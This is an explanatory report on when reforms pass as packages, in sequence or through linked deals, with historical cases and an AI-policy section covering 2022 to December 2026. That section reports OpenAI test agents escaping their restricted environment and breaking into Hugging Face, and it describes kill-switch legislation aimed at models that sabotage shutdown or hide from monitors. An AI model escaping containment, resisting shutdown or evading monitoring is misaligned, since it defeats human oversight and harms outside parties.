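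Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading probably benefits society, while systematic trading can produce this paradox. Uslaner and Davis (1975), also titled *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that it can also arise under a unanimity rule. The result depends on what legislators are trading. If each levee cost the other districts 2 instead of 3, it would be worth building, and the same three deals would leave every district 2 better off.

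The trouble arises because each deal leaves somebody out. When North and South make their deal, they gain 4 between them and East loses 6. If East paid them 2.5 each to call it off, all three would be better off. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* notes that trades harm outsiders when people cannot make full bargains of this sort, and legislators usually can't pay each other openly.

Deals of this kind can also break down. Suppose each district wants only its own levee, and North and South have agreed to build theirs. East can offer to keep supporting North's levee if North stops supporting South's. North would gain 5 instead of 2, and East would lose 3 instead of 6, so both prefer the new deal. But South and East can then vote down North's levee together. No district then gains or loses anything, which gives North and South a reason to make their original agreement again.

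Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* describes how about half a dozen researchers found, at about the same time, that such cycles almost always arise when majorities form by trading support. Putting both levees into one bill and banning amendments would prevent East from making its offer. A package is therefore more stable than a set of promises, but it protects wasteful projects just as well as useful ones.

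Safety rules are usually the reverse of these levees, because the cost falls on one industry and the benefits are spread widely. Under simple majority rule, they may not need any vote trades. If some other obstacle leaves a safety bill a few votes short, its sponsor may still have to win those votes by adding local projects. Adding three projects that each waste 1 would leave a net gain of 17 from a rule worth 20, but a net loss of 1 from a rule worth 2.

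### Adding and removing issues in a negotiation

International negotiators can also add or remove issues, or bring in other parties. Sebenius (1983) used international cases to examine the effects of these changes in *Negotiation arithmetic*.

Suppose one country wants inspections of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Inspections would make it 4 points better off but its rival 2 points worse off, because the rival would lose secrecy. The rival wants access to the first country's markets, which would make the rival 5 points better off and the first country 3 points worse off. Neither proposal can succeed alone. Together they leave the first country 1 point better off and the rival 3 points better off, so both can accept.

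Then the rival's foreign minister also asks for concessions over a disputed island, which would mean a loss of 4 for the first country and a gain of 3 for the rival. The first country would now lose 3 overall, so it rejects the deal. Adding an issue had made agreement possible, but adding this second one prevented it. Sebenius analyses both effects, along with a third, in which a powerful party adds an issue to gain at the other's expense.

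Negotiators of past treaties have both left issues out and added them. Leaving out underground tests helped the 1963 test ban succeed, and adding trade restrictions strengthened the Montreal Protocol, but adding HFCs to that protocol took seven years.

Sebenius also warned that added issues bring complexity, extra costs and unforeseen connections. A linked agreement can be fragile even after everyone signs it. If each half independently has a 10 percent chance of a serious dispute in any year, and a dispute over either half ends both, the combined agreement has a 19 percent chance of collapsing that year. Governments that link laboratory inspections to trade may therefore lose the inspections because of a dispute over steel.

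### Attention, staff and united opponents

In these simple models, lawmakers can consider any number of proposals. After a crisis, however, leaders may allow time for only one vote before moving on to other business. At most one of five separate bills could then become law, whereas a package could enact all five reforms. But a long bill takes more time to write and check, unless much of the text already exists, as with the Patriot Act.

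Agencies also have a limited capacity to enforce new laws. If five new laws each require 40 inspectors, the government needs 200. An agency that can train 50 a year will take four years to enforce them all, and some of the rules will go unenforced until then. Congress can pass a package in one vote and still phase in its parts, as it did with double hulls for oil tankers.

*Design of reforms with time‐inconsistent voters* points out that gradual reform can lose the benefits of measures that depend on one another and increase the administrative burden. For example, an agency may have to apply the old rules to some companies and the new ones to others. The paper argues that governments sometimes choose inefficient gradual reforms because voters give too much weight to immediate costs.

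A package can also unite opponents. Suppose it takes $20 million to defeat a popular safety bill, and three industries are each willing to spend $10 million to defeat the rule that affects them. Three separate bills would all pass, but if reformers combine them, the industries can pool $30 million and defeat the package. Combining bills can instead help reformers if it also unites supporters. If each bill alone could be defeated for $8 million, all three would fail separately, but a package backed by doctors, engineers and victims' families might survive because defeating it would take $40 million, more than the industries' combined $30 million.

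Industries have less reason to unite against reforms if each benefits from the rules imposed on the others, as in Martinelli and Tommasi's argument. Reformers can also weaken a coalition of opponents by removing a provision that one member opposes, as Congress did in 1938 when it dropped FDA control of advertising from the drug bill.

### Conditions that favour each option

| Option | Conditions that favour it | Main danger |
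|---|---|---|
| One package | The reforms work only together, or each hurts a different group with a veto while every such group gains from the whole. Their effects are fairly well known, and there is time for only one vote. | One large loser or a united opposition defeats everything. |
| Separate bills at the same time | Each reform is useful alone, a majority can pass it without the others, and the legislature has time for several votes. Combining them would unite their opponents. | The easiest bill passes and interest in the others fades. |
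| Planned sequence | Nobody knows whether the full reform will work, but a first step would show this quickly and cost little to undo. Delay does little harm, and the first step creates supporters for the next. | The policy window closes, or a group blocks the step that hurts it after benefiting from the earlier ones. |
| Issue linkage | Each side cares most about a different matter and gains from the combined deal. Both can check that the other is keeping its promises. | An extra issue turns one side against the deal, or a dispute over one matter ends cooperation on both. |

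## Experiments and government experience with combined reforms

The models take each group's gains and losses as given, but a politician who adds a second reform to a bill has to guess whether it will attract more support than it loses. Researchers have tested this with US climate policy, because campaigners for a "Green New Deal" wanted to combine emissions cuts with jobs, housing and health care.

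### Survey experiments on climate packages

For *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) surveyed 2,476 Americans in June and July 2019. Each respondent chose between two hypothetical climate packages, three times. The packages varied at random in six elements: an economic programme, a social programme, a carbon tax, an increase in household energy costs, the level of government spending and the party of the sponsors. This randomisation meant that Bergquist and colleagues could estimate the effect of including affordable housing, for example, by comparing how often people chose packages with and without it.

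| Change to the package | Effect on how often people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 |
| Affordable housing | +11 |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 |
| Free college tuition | +8 |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 |
| Carbon tax | +4 to +6 |
| Spending of $500 billion a year instead of $100 billion | −9 |
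| Household energy costs up by $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 |
| Household energy costs up by $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 |

Free college and government health insurance attracted Democrats but put off Republicans, who were indifferent to affordable housing and the minimum wage. In an essay promoting the strategy, Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) wrote that such combinations expand support "even among Republicans". In the published experiment, however, none of the seven social and economic programmes clearly increased Republican support.

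A second experiment with the same people varied the climate measures. A requirement for clean electricity added 10 or 11 points, about as much as the most popular social programmes. Closing coal plants by 2030 gained about 9 points among Democrats and lost about 9 among Republicans. Eliminating petrol cars was unpopular with both parties.

The computer set each package's cost separately from its contents, so a job guarantee could appear in a package that cost only $100 billion a year. A real guarantee might cost far more. If it raised spending to $500 billion, its 12-point gain would shrink to about 3 points, and a larger increase in energy bills would more than cancel what remained.

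The respondents also had to choose one package from each pair, even if they disliked both. Suppose 45 out of 100 people would vote for a climate bill with or without a housing programme, and the other 55 would vote against both versions. If all 45 supporters and 15 of the opponents prefer the version with the programme, that version wins the comparison by 60 to 40 but would still get only 45 votes.

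Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* by asking people how strongly they supported each proposal. In August and September 2021, they randomly divided 2,521 American adults into five groups. One group judged four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity requirement, with nothing added. Each of the other groups judged the same policies with a different kind of addition.

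None of the additions increased support. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), a pause in new environmental regulations lowered the average by 0.08, equivalent to about a quarter of respondents moving down one step on the four-step scale. The pause was meant to appeal to conservatives, but their support hardly changed, while average support among liberals fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Social justice measures, such as a commission to monitor how policies affect marginalised groups, lowered the average by 0.05, mainly because support fell among conservatives. Infrastructure and economic redistribution made no clear difference.

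The redistribution result conflicts most directly with Bergquist and colleagues' findings. Marshall and colleagues tested different measures, including a tax increase on households earning over $400,000 and monthly cash payments, and did not mention costs or sponsors. Their margin of error also includes a gain of about 0.04, equivalent to one person in eight moving up one step. The two studies are compatible if redistribution makes a climate package more attractive than its alternatives but converts few opponents of climate packages.

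Other research suggests that the design of a package affects public support. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, an experiment with 9,115 people in the United States and Germany, found that packaging made policies seem more effective but more restrictive. Complicated packages could draw attention to their most costly parts, although combining popular and unpopular measures could still raise support. Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* (2026) reports a study in which adding symbolic measures to costly climate policies increased support. According to Hertie School, people care whether elites are exempt from the burden.

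The legislator who casts the deciding vote has enormous influence, which a survey that counts everyone equally doesn't measure. Marshall and colleagues suggest that lawmakers combine policies mainly to win over particular colleagues, as in the vote-trading models. A provision the public doesn't care about can be well worth adding if it wins the fiftieth senator's vote.

### New Zealand after 1984

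New Zealand's Labour Party won a snap election in July 1984 during a run on the currency, and the government devalued it within days. Interest rates were at 20 percent, according to Reason's *The Incredible Shrinking State*. Over the next few years the finance minister, Roger Douglas, floated the currency, abolished most farm subsidies, cut tariffs and turned government departments into companies, many of which were later sold. *Economic and Other Ideas Behind the New Zealand Reforms* (Easton, 1994) dates the programme from 1984 to the early 1990s, so it was more a rapid series of decisions than a single package.

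In his 1993 book, quoted in the NZ Herald, Douglas advised reformers to move in "quantum leaps" before interest groups could organise. Breaking Views' *Sir Roger Douglas Timeless Wisdom* (2023) records his argument that large packages let a government compensate a group that loses from one reform with gains from another. He also thought reformers should not wait for agreement, writing in the NZ Herald that, in his experience, interest groups reached consensus on good decisions only after the government had made them.

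In the tax reform of October 1986, the government introduced a 10 percent tax on most goods and services and compensated people by cutting income tax and increasing payments to poorer families. Farmers got a worse deal, at least at first, because they lost their subsidies quickly while tariffs on the goods they bought came down more slowly.

Labour's share of the vote initially rose, from 43 to 48 percent in the August 1987 election. The stock market crashed two months later, unemployment kept rising, and Prime Minister David Lange stopped Douglas's plan for a flat income tax. In 1990 Labour won only 35 percent and lost office. The National Party then continued the reforms under Ruth Richardson, cut welfare benefits, and almost lost its majority in 1993. The Hoover Institution argues that reform lost momentum under both governments when the prime minister stopped supporting the finance minister.

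In 1993 New Zealanders voted to replace their electoral system with proportional representation, partly because both main parties had carried out reforms that many of their voters had not expected. Bhatnagar (2000), in *Rogernomics In The Era Of MMP*, questioned whether any government could repeat Douglas's approach under the new system. No party won a majority again until 2020. The earlier reforms mostly lasted, but the reaction to them added veto players.

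Douglas's argument about compensation resembles the example of the three industries, which each accept their own loss because they gain from the others' reforms. But those industries could block any bill, while New Zealand's had no such power because parliament had a single chamber and a united cabinet with a majority could pass almost anything. Martinelli and Tommasi's model therefore does not explain why Douglas needed large packages. The packages probably helped more by giving opponents less time to organise and making the losses easier to defend.

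### Poland in January 1990

Leszek Balcerowicz had a plan for the Polish economy long before he had any prospect of using it. He told Wellisz (2017), in *Window of Opportunity*, that in the 1970s he had assembled a team to study economic reform. After the communist government imposed martial law in 1981, the team went on to study privatisation and free markets without expecting to see either. When the Solidarity trade union movement formed a government in 1989, he agreed to become finance minister on condition that reform would be "massive, rapid, and radical" and that he could bring his team.

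Balcerowicz believed that people are unusually willing to accept radical change for a short time after a political breakthrough, a period he called "extraordinary politics". It is similar to Kingdon's policy window, but its length depends on the public's patience. Balcerowicz concluded that the main changes should start together as a package, and that spending time explaining them would waste the opportunity.

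Poland's parliament passed about ten laws in the last days of December 1989. From 1 January 1990, the government freed most prices, cut subsidies, restrained wages in state companies and let people exchange zlotys for foreign currency at a single fixed rate. Solidarity held only 161 of the 460 seats in the lower house, so it needed votes from parties that had governed under communism. Those parties had little public support left and no convincing alternative. Balcerowicz told Wellisz that passing the reforms was fairly easy, but he wrongly attributed this to Solidarity having a parliamentary majority.

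Poland's reformers had a good reason not to proceed one step at a time. In August 1989 the last communist government had freed food prices without controlling the money supply, and by October prices were rising by more than 50 percent a month. In Dewatripont and Roland's terms, a half-finished reform was extremely harmful, so a trial period would have been a poor way to learn. Their model can therefore justify a package of reforms in a case like this.

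Balcerowicz (1994), in *Economic Transition in Central and Eastern Europe*, wanted both stabilisation and privatisation to go at close to maximum speed, but acknowledged that some parts of the transition take longer than others. Selling large state companies took many years. Reforms also need staff to carry them out, even when a government can pass the laws quickly. Balcerowicz told Wellisz that with more people he would also have changed pensions and health care.

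Monthly inflation fell from almost 80 percent in January 1990 to about 5 percent by March. More than a million people were out of work by the end of the year. Balcerowicz argued that some of them had already been idle in state companies, and that delay would have done more harm. He also said there were no massive protests in the first two years. But in the presidential election of November 1990, the prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, came third with 18 percent, behind a businessman almost nobody had heard of a few months earlier. In 1993 a party descended from the communists won the parliamentary election.

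The new government kept most of the market economy, and Balcerowicz returned as finance minister in 1997. By his figures, income per person rose from about 30 percent of Germany's in 1989 to about 60 percent. As in New Zealand, the reforms lasted longer than the governments that made them. This example may therefore encourage politicians who want their policies to survive more than those who want to stay in office.

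Both countries are prominent examples of successful rapid reform, at least in the sense that the policies passed and lasted. Tompson (2009) notes that research on economic reform long concentrated on such large changes of direction, often during crises, and gave less attention to reform in normal times. We can't infer from these two cases how many governments tried to move as quickly and failed.

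### The Dodd-Frank Act

The United States responded to the 2008 financial crisis with one very large law, the Dodd-Frank Act. President Obama signed it in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. Its 16 parts created a consumer protection agency and a council to watch for risks across the financial system, moved much of the trade in derivatives into clearing houses, and restricted banks' speculative trading with their own money. It also gave regulators a way to wind down large financial companies that were failing. Higher capital requirements came mainly through the international Basel III standards.

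The Senate passed the final bill 60 to 39, with no votes to spare because its rules required 60 to end debate. The consumer agency would have had trouble passing alone, since banks and most Republicans opposed it. Because it was part of the larger bill, senators who wanted other reforms had to accept it too. The bill's sponsors also made concessions to some opponents. They exempted most car dealers from the consumer agency's oversight, and they dropped a $19 billion charge on large financial companies to keep the vote of Scott Brown, a Republican from Massachusetts. They postponed reform of the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

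The reforms were decided as a package only once, when Congress voted, because the law left most of the details to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 390 rules that agencies had to write. Six years after the vote, they had finished about 70 percent. Regulators did not finish the rule on banks' trading with their own money until December 2013, and companies did not have to comply until 2015. In 2024 several agencies proposed, for the third time, a rule on bonuses that encourage excessive risk. Each rule gave the affected companies a new chance to lobby, when the public was paying little attention and supporters could no longer trade one part of the law for another.

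Opponents later rolled back Dodd-Frank in the same piecemeal way. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Sixteen Democratic senators voted for the change, which they could present as help for local and regional banks. A bill to repeal or rewrite much more of the law had passed the House in 2017 but stalled in the Senate.

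Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve said in a review that looser rules and less assertive supervision after the 2018 law had contributed. But the law still allowed the Fed to apply stricter rules to banks of that size, and the bank had also managed its risks badly.

The theory that benefits protect a reform explains the consumer agency less well. By its own count, the agency had won consumers about $20 billion by the end of 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff, and Congress cut its maximum funding almost in half. Based on Olson's theory, one reason may be that each consumer had gained only a little, usually without knowing the agency was responsible, while the companies knew how much it had cost them.

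### From Build Back Better to the Inflation Reduction Act

In 2021 Democrats in Congress came close to testing the strategy Bergquist and colleagues had studied. Their Build Back Better bill combined clean energy subsidies with preschool, child care, paid family leave, affordable housing and payments to parents. An early budget plan allowed $3.5 trillion over ten years, and the House passed a version costing about $2 trillion in November 2021.

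Democrats had first tried to link the bill to a separate one for roads, bridges and other infrastructure. Progressive members of the House refused to pass the infrastructure bill until centrists committed to Build Back Better. After weeks of delay, most progressives settled for a written promise from several House centrists, and the infrastructure bill became law in November. In December Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia who had made no such promise, said he would vote against Build Back Better, which was enough to stop it because the Senate was evenly divided.

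This resembles the problem in the three-industries example, where a group can block the last reform after gaining from the earlier ones. Linking the two bills might not have worked even if progressives had kept to it, since Manchin might have given up both. But passing the infrastructure bill first removed whatever pressure the link had put on him.

Manchin and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, agreed on a much smaller bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, in July 2022. It spent an estimated $369 billion on energy and climate, mostly through tax credits. It also let Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, negotiate some drug prices, and introduced a minimum tax on large companies. It dropped the preschool, child care, paid leave and housing programmes. Marshall and colleagues note that, to win over moderates such as Manchin, the bill also included provisions for oil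 and gas producers. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and President Biden signed it in August.

Affordable housing had been the most popular social programme in the 2019 survey, but it was still dropped because Manchin was worried about inflation and the national debt. The survey's finding of lower support for costlier packages was a better guide to the outcome than the popularity of the added programmes.

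Manchin's experience also shows that political leaders may be unable to deliver legislation they promise for later. In return for his support, Democratic leaders had agreed to pass a separate law to speed up permits for energy projects. Republicans and some progressives opposed it, and it failed in the Senate that December. Congress approved a pipeline he wanted, along with some changes to permitting rules, only when it had to raise the debt limit in 2023.

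Supporters hoped the Inflation Reduction Act would be difficult to repeal because most investment in new clean energy factories went to districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending energy tax credits. In July, nearly all of them voted for President Trump's tax and spending law, which ended or shortened many of the credits. Tax credits for electric cars ended in September 2025. To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 2026 or be in service by the end of 2027.

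But Congress kept credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture into the 2030s, and left Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices largely in place. The surviving energy credits had supporters among Republicans and in industries not closely identified with climate policy. A programme's benefits therefore seem to have given it some protection from repeal, but less when a party saw the programme as its opponents' achievement and wanted the money for tax cuts.

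The credits also had little time to build support. Many factories were still under construction in 2025, and in a 2023 poll by the *Washington Post* and the University of Maryland, about seven in ten Americans said they knew little or nothing about the law. More time might have helped, but nobody can say how much would have been enough. The claim that a crisis was not yet severe enough has the same weakness.

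### Starting with benefits in climate policy

Research on climate policy sequencing explains why a government might choose subsidies before taxes even if it had the votes for both. Jonas Meckling and co-authors (2015, 2017) argued that governments should support clean industries first and introduce carbon prices later. Early subsidies help companies expand and make clean technology cheaper. Those companies then want stricter climate policy, and the cheaper technology lowers the cost of that policy for everyone else. Michael Pahle and co-authors (2018) described sequencing more broadly as using each step to remove obstacles to the next, including high costs, opposition from losers, weak institutions and free riding by other countries.

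Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) credits political scientist Nina Kelsey with the term "green spiral" for a process in which industry and policy strengthen each other. The Montreal Protocol's "start and strengthen" design worked similarly, since stricter limits rewarded companies that were making substitutes.

Germany and California are the usual examples of combined climate reforms. From 2000 Germany guaranteed renewable energy producers a high price for 20 years, which helped create a mass market for solar panels and drive down their cost. In 2021 it introduced a national carbon price on heating and transport fuels. From 2002 California required its utilities to buy renewable electricity. In 2006 it passed a law to limit emissions, and about six years later it started a carbon market. Its legislature extended the market in 2017 by a two-thirds vote, with a few Republicans in favour.

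These histories fit the theory, but voters in both places also cared about the environment, so these places might have adopted carbon prices anyway. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* that most of the evidence comes from case studies of places that lead on climate policy, and concerns interest groups more than voters.

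Montfort and colleagues surveyed Swiss voters just before a referendum on a stricter climate law in June 2021. People who thought that earlier subsidies and similar policies had worked were less opposed to higher carbon prices. People in areas with more charging stations for electric cars were also more willing to accept a carbon price on transport. The link between a good opinion of past policies and support for new ones was especially clear among conservatives and people who did not consider climate change important.

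The experiment randomly varied the design of the carbon price but could not randomly assign people's opinions of past policies or the number of charging stations near their homes. People who like climate policy may judge old policies generously, and companies may build charging stations where such people live. In the referendum, 51.6 percent of voters rejected the law, so any support that earlier benefits had created was not enough to pass it. *Public support for more ambitious climate policies*, a German survey experiment, found that making existing policies more ambitious reduced support, especially when the description focused on higher carbon prices instead of a mix of measures.

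Sequencing can produce gains that are hard to reverse by repealing a policy. If subsidies make solar panels cheaper, the panels stay cheaper after the subsidies end, including in countries that didn't pay for them. Montfort and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the Inflation Reduction Act could be a first step towards more ambitious American policy. Congress cut back the act two years later, but batteries and solar panels remained cheaper than they had been in 2000.

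Safety rules for a dangerous technology would need different supporters than clean energy policy. A law that makes DNA companies screen their orders creates customers for screening software, and the firms that sell it would gain from stricter requirements. DNA companies that already screen might also want the law to cover cheaper competitors that don't. But these firms would probably be much smaller than the clean energy industry, and voters would notice cheaper screening less than a cheaper car. A government could still pay for better software first, which would reduce the cost of a later mandate even if it created few new lobbyists.

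## AI policy from 2022 to December 2026

Most of the cases so far are famous because they ended in reform, which makes them a biased sample. The AI case avoids that bias because its outcome is not yet known, but this also makes it harder to judge. By early December 2026, three American states had adopted safety laws for the most powerful models. Congress had many proposals but had passed no law on model safety, so it was still at the second of the six steps from attention to lasting safety.

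### From ChatGPT to the first state laws

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, showing millions of people at about the same time what language models could do. Governments that had left AI to specialists took it up within months, even though the release was not a disaster. The European Commission had already proposed an AI Act in April 2021, but the draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added duties for those models before adopting the act in 2024, much as Congress in 1938 added a safety check on new drugs to a bill it already had.

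In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that such models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute to test such models.

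President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need Congress to do so, because Biden had issued it as an executive order. The order had reached implementation, the fourth step, but had no protection against a change of government. The institutes survived under new names. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and companies voluntarily give it their models to test.

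States went further. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York adopted its RAISE Act that December. Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Unlike the other two laws, it requires outside auditors to check developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. None of these laws followed a large accident with an AI model, so they are good evidence that legislators can act on warnings alone, at least when the rules mostly require companies to disclose and check what they are doing.

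### Congress and the state laws

Republican leaders and the White House tried to stop states from passing such laws before Congress had passed any of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Supporters then tried to put the freeze in the annual defence bill. Negotiators left it out in December, again because members of both parties opposed it, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*.

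Trump then signed an executive order directing federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal funds, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). A president can use such an order to threaten states, but only Congress can replace their laws with a national one.

By the spring of 2026, many members of Congress were already alarmed. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House round table in April. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected customers. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to act in time.

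The Trump administration was wavering too. In May 2026, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in the Washington Examiner article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* that some Trump officials wanted to regulate AI models like new drugs. In early June, Trump signed an order that gave more attention to the national security risks of the most powerful models.

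On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defined catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, or pay up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states could not regulate how companies build AI models, although they could still regulate how people use them. Both the audits and the limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

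Industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised the freeze, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Three Democrats who led their party's House AI commission, including Ted Lieu of California, rejected the draft the day it appeared. They wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

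Voters were probably also ready for regulation. Hendrix cites a survey from earlier in 2026 in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Kingdon's terms, the problem, the proposals and much of the political support were in place by June. Agreement on state law and the president's support were still missing.

### What the July incident changed

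In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI software. OpenAI disclosed its role on Tuesday, 21 July, and by the end of that week members of Congress had put forward several AI bills. The dates make the incident a less clear example of a focusing event than it first appears.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Warner proposed this before OpenAI disclosed the incident. After the disclosure, Warner cited the incident as proof that such testing was necessary.

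The most important bill was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which carried the safety rules from the June draft. Its sponsors introduced it on Thursday, 23 July, according to the *Congressional Record*, but two other sources give different dates. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives June, which probably comes from the earlier draft. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives "Tuesday", which would be the day of the disclosure.

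The bill therefore followed the disclosure by two days, but the incident can't explain most of what was in it. The text its sponsors released, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, the morning after the disclosure, and a national system of audits and incident reports can't be written overnight. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office also traced the bill to the June draft in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The incident did give the sponsors a better argument for the bill they had already written, and one of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the AI system that had broken out "just this week".

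The FRONTIER Act would create a senior post in the Commerce Department to license outside auditors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power goes well beyond disclosure and would let the government act before anyone was hurt.

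Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Big developers would have to keep the ability to shut their models down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. According to Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, the bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that earn their company at least $500 million a year. The department could act if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid what it was doing from monitoring systems, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage that its developer did not intend. Orders would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might begin by cutting a model's computing power or disabling one of its abilities. A company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime.

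A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that brings in $500 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue brings in about $55 million a day and might decide that a short delay was worth the fine.

Anadolu calls OpenAI's disclosure the bill's immediate catalyst, but the bill does not fit the incident very well. Its emergency powers generally apply to dangerous behaviour outside controlled testing, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. If Lieu and Moran had written the bill in response to the incident, they would probably have covered it more clearly. More likely, they were already working on the bill and the incident persuaded them to introduce it that week.

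The incident had a clearer effect on what lawmakers proposed later. On 9 September, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the break-in when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Their bill would have a federal standards agency develop ways for organisations to track AI agents and check who built them. Other members proposed bills to make developers liable when their agents hack someone. Proposals in Congress had concentrated on AI models and state law before July, but afterwards some dealt specifically with agents that act without supervision.

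None of this had become law by early December. On the six-step scale, the incident raised attention and produced some new proposals, but did not get any existing ones adopted.

### The companies' calls and the president's answer

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

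Olson's theory suggests that a few rich companies facing costly rules should organise against them, so these statements need some explanation. The leaders may have been frightened. They may also have faced a free-rider problem, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while a rule that binds everyone costs each company less. More cynically, they may have favoured regulation because big companies can afford audits more easily than smaller competitors can. Calling for regulation without backing a particular bill also commits them to little. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) observes that nobody knew how much oversight the companies would accept.

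Trump rejected the calls on 14 September. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and said the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax". The Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said the day before that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Two days later, 107 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. The House was due to leave at the end of that week and not return until after the November elections.

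The administration did negotiate with China. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Like the hotline of 1963, these measures require little of either country and do not limit what either can build.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House. The six were Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. They agreed that internal and outside auditors should assess the safety of their systems. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

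The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, objected that companies could simply stop being morally bound. The chairman, Josh Hawley of Missouri, broke with most fellow Republicans by arguing that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked for more public reporting of incidents. He warned that agents now work too fast for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. The senators did not agree on what to do next.

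INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, shows that self-regulation can be serious, but utilities also had a federal regulator that could shut their plants. The signers of the White House accord have no such regulator. An AI company may also care less about a rival's accident than a utility does, because customers can switch to another model.

### Why the administration prefers voluntary measures

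The administration mainly argues that strict rules would slow American companies in a race with China. AP adds that Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market. Both reasons resemble the free-rider problem between countries, since the United States would bear the losses from a delay that might benefit everybody.

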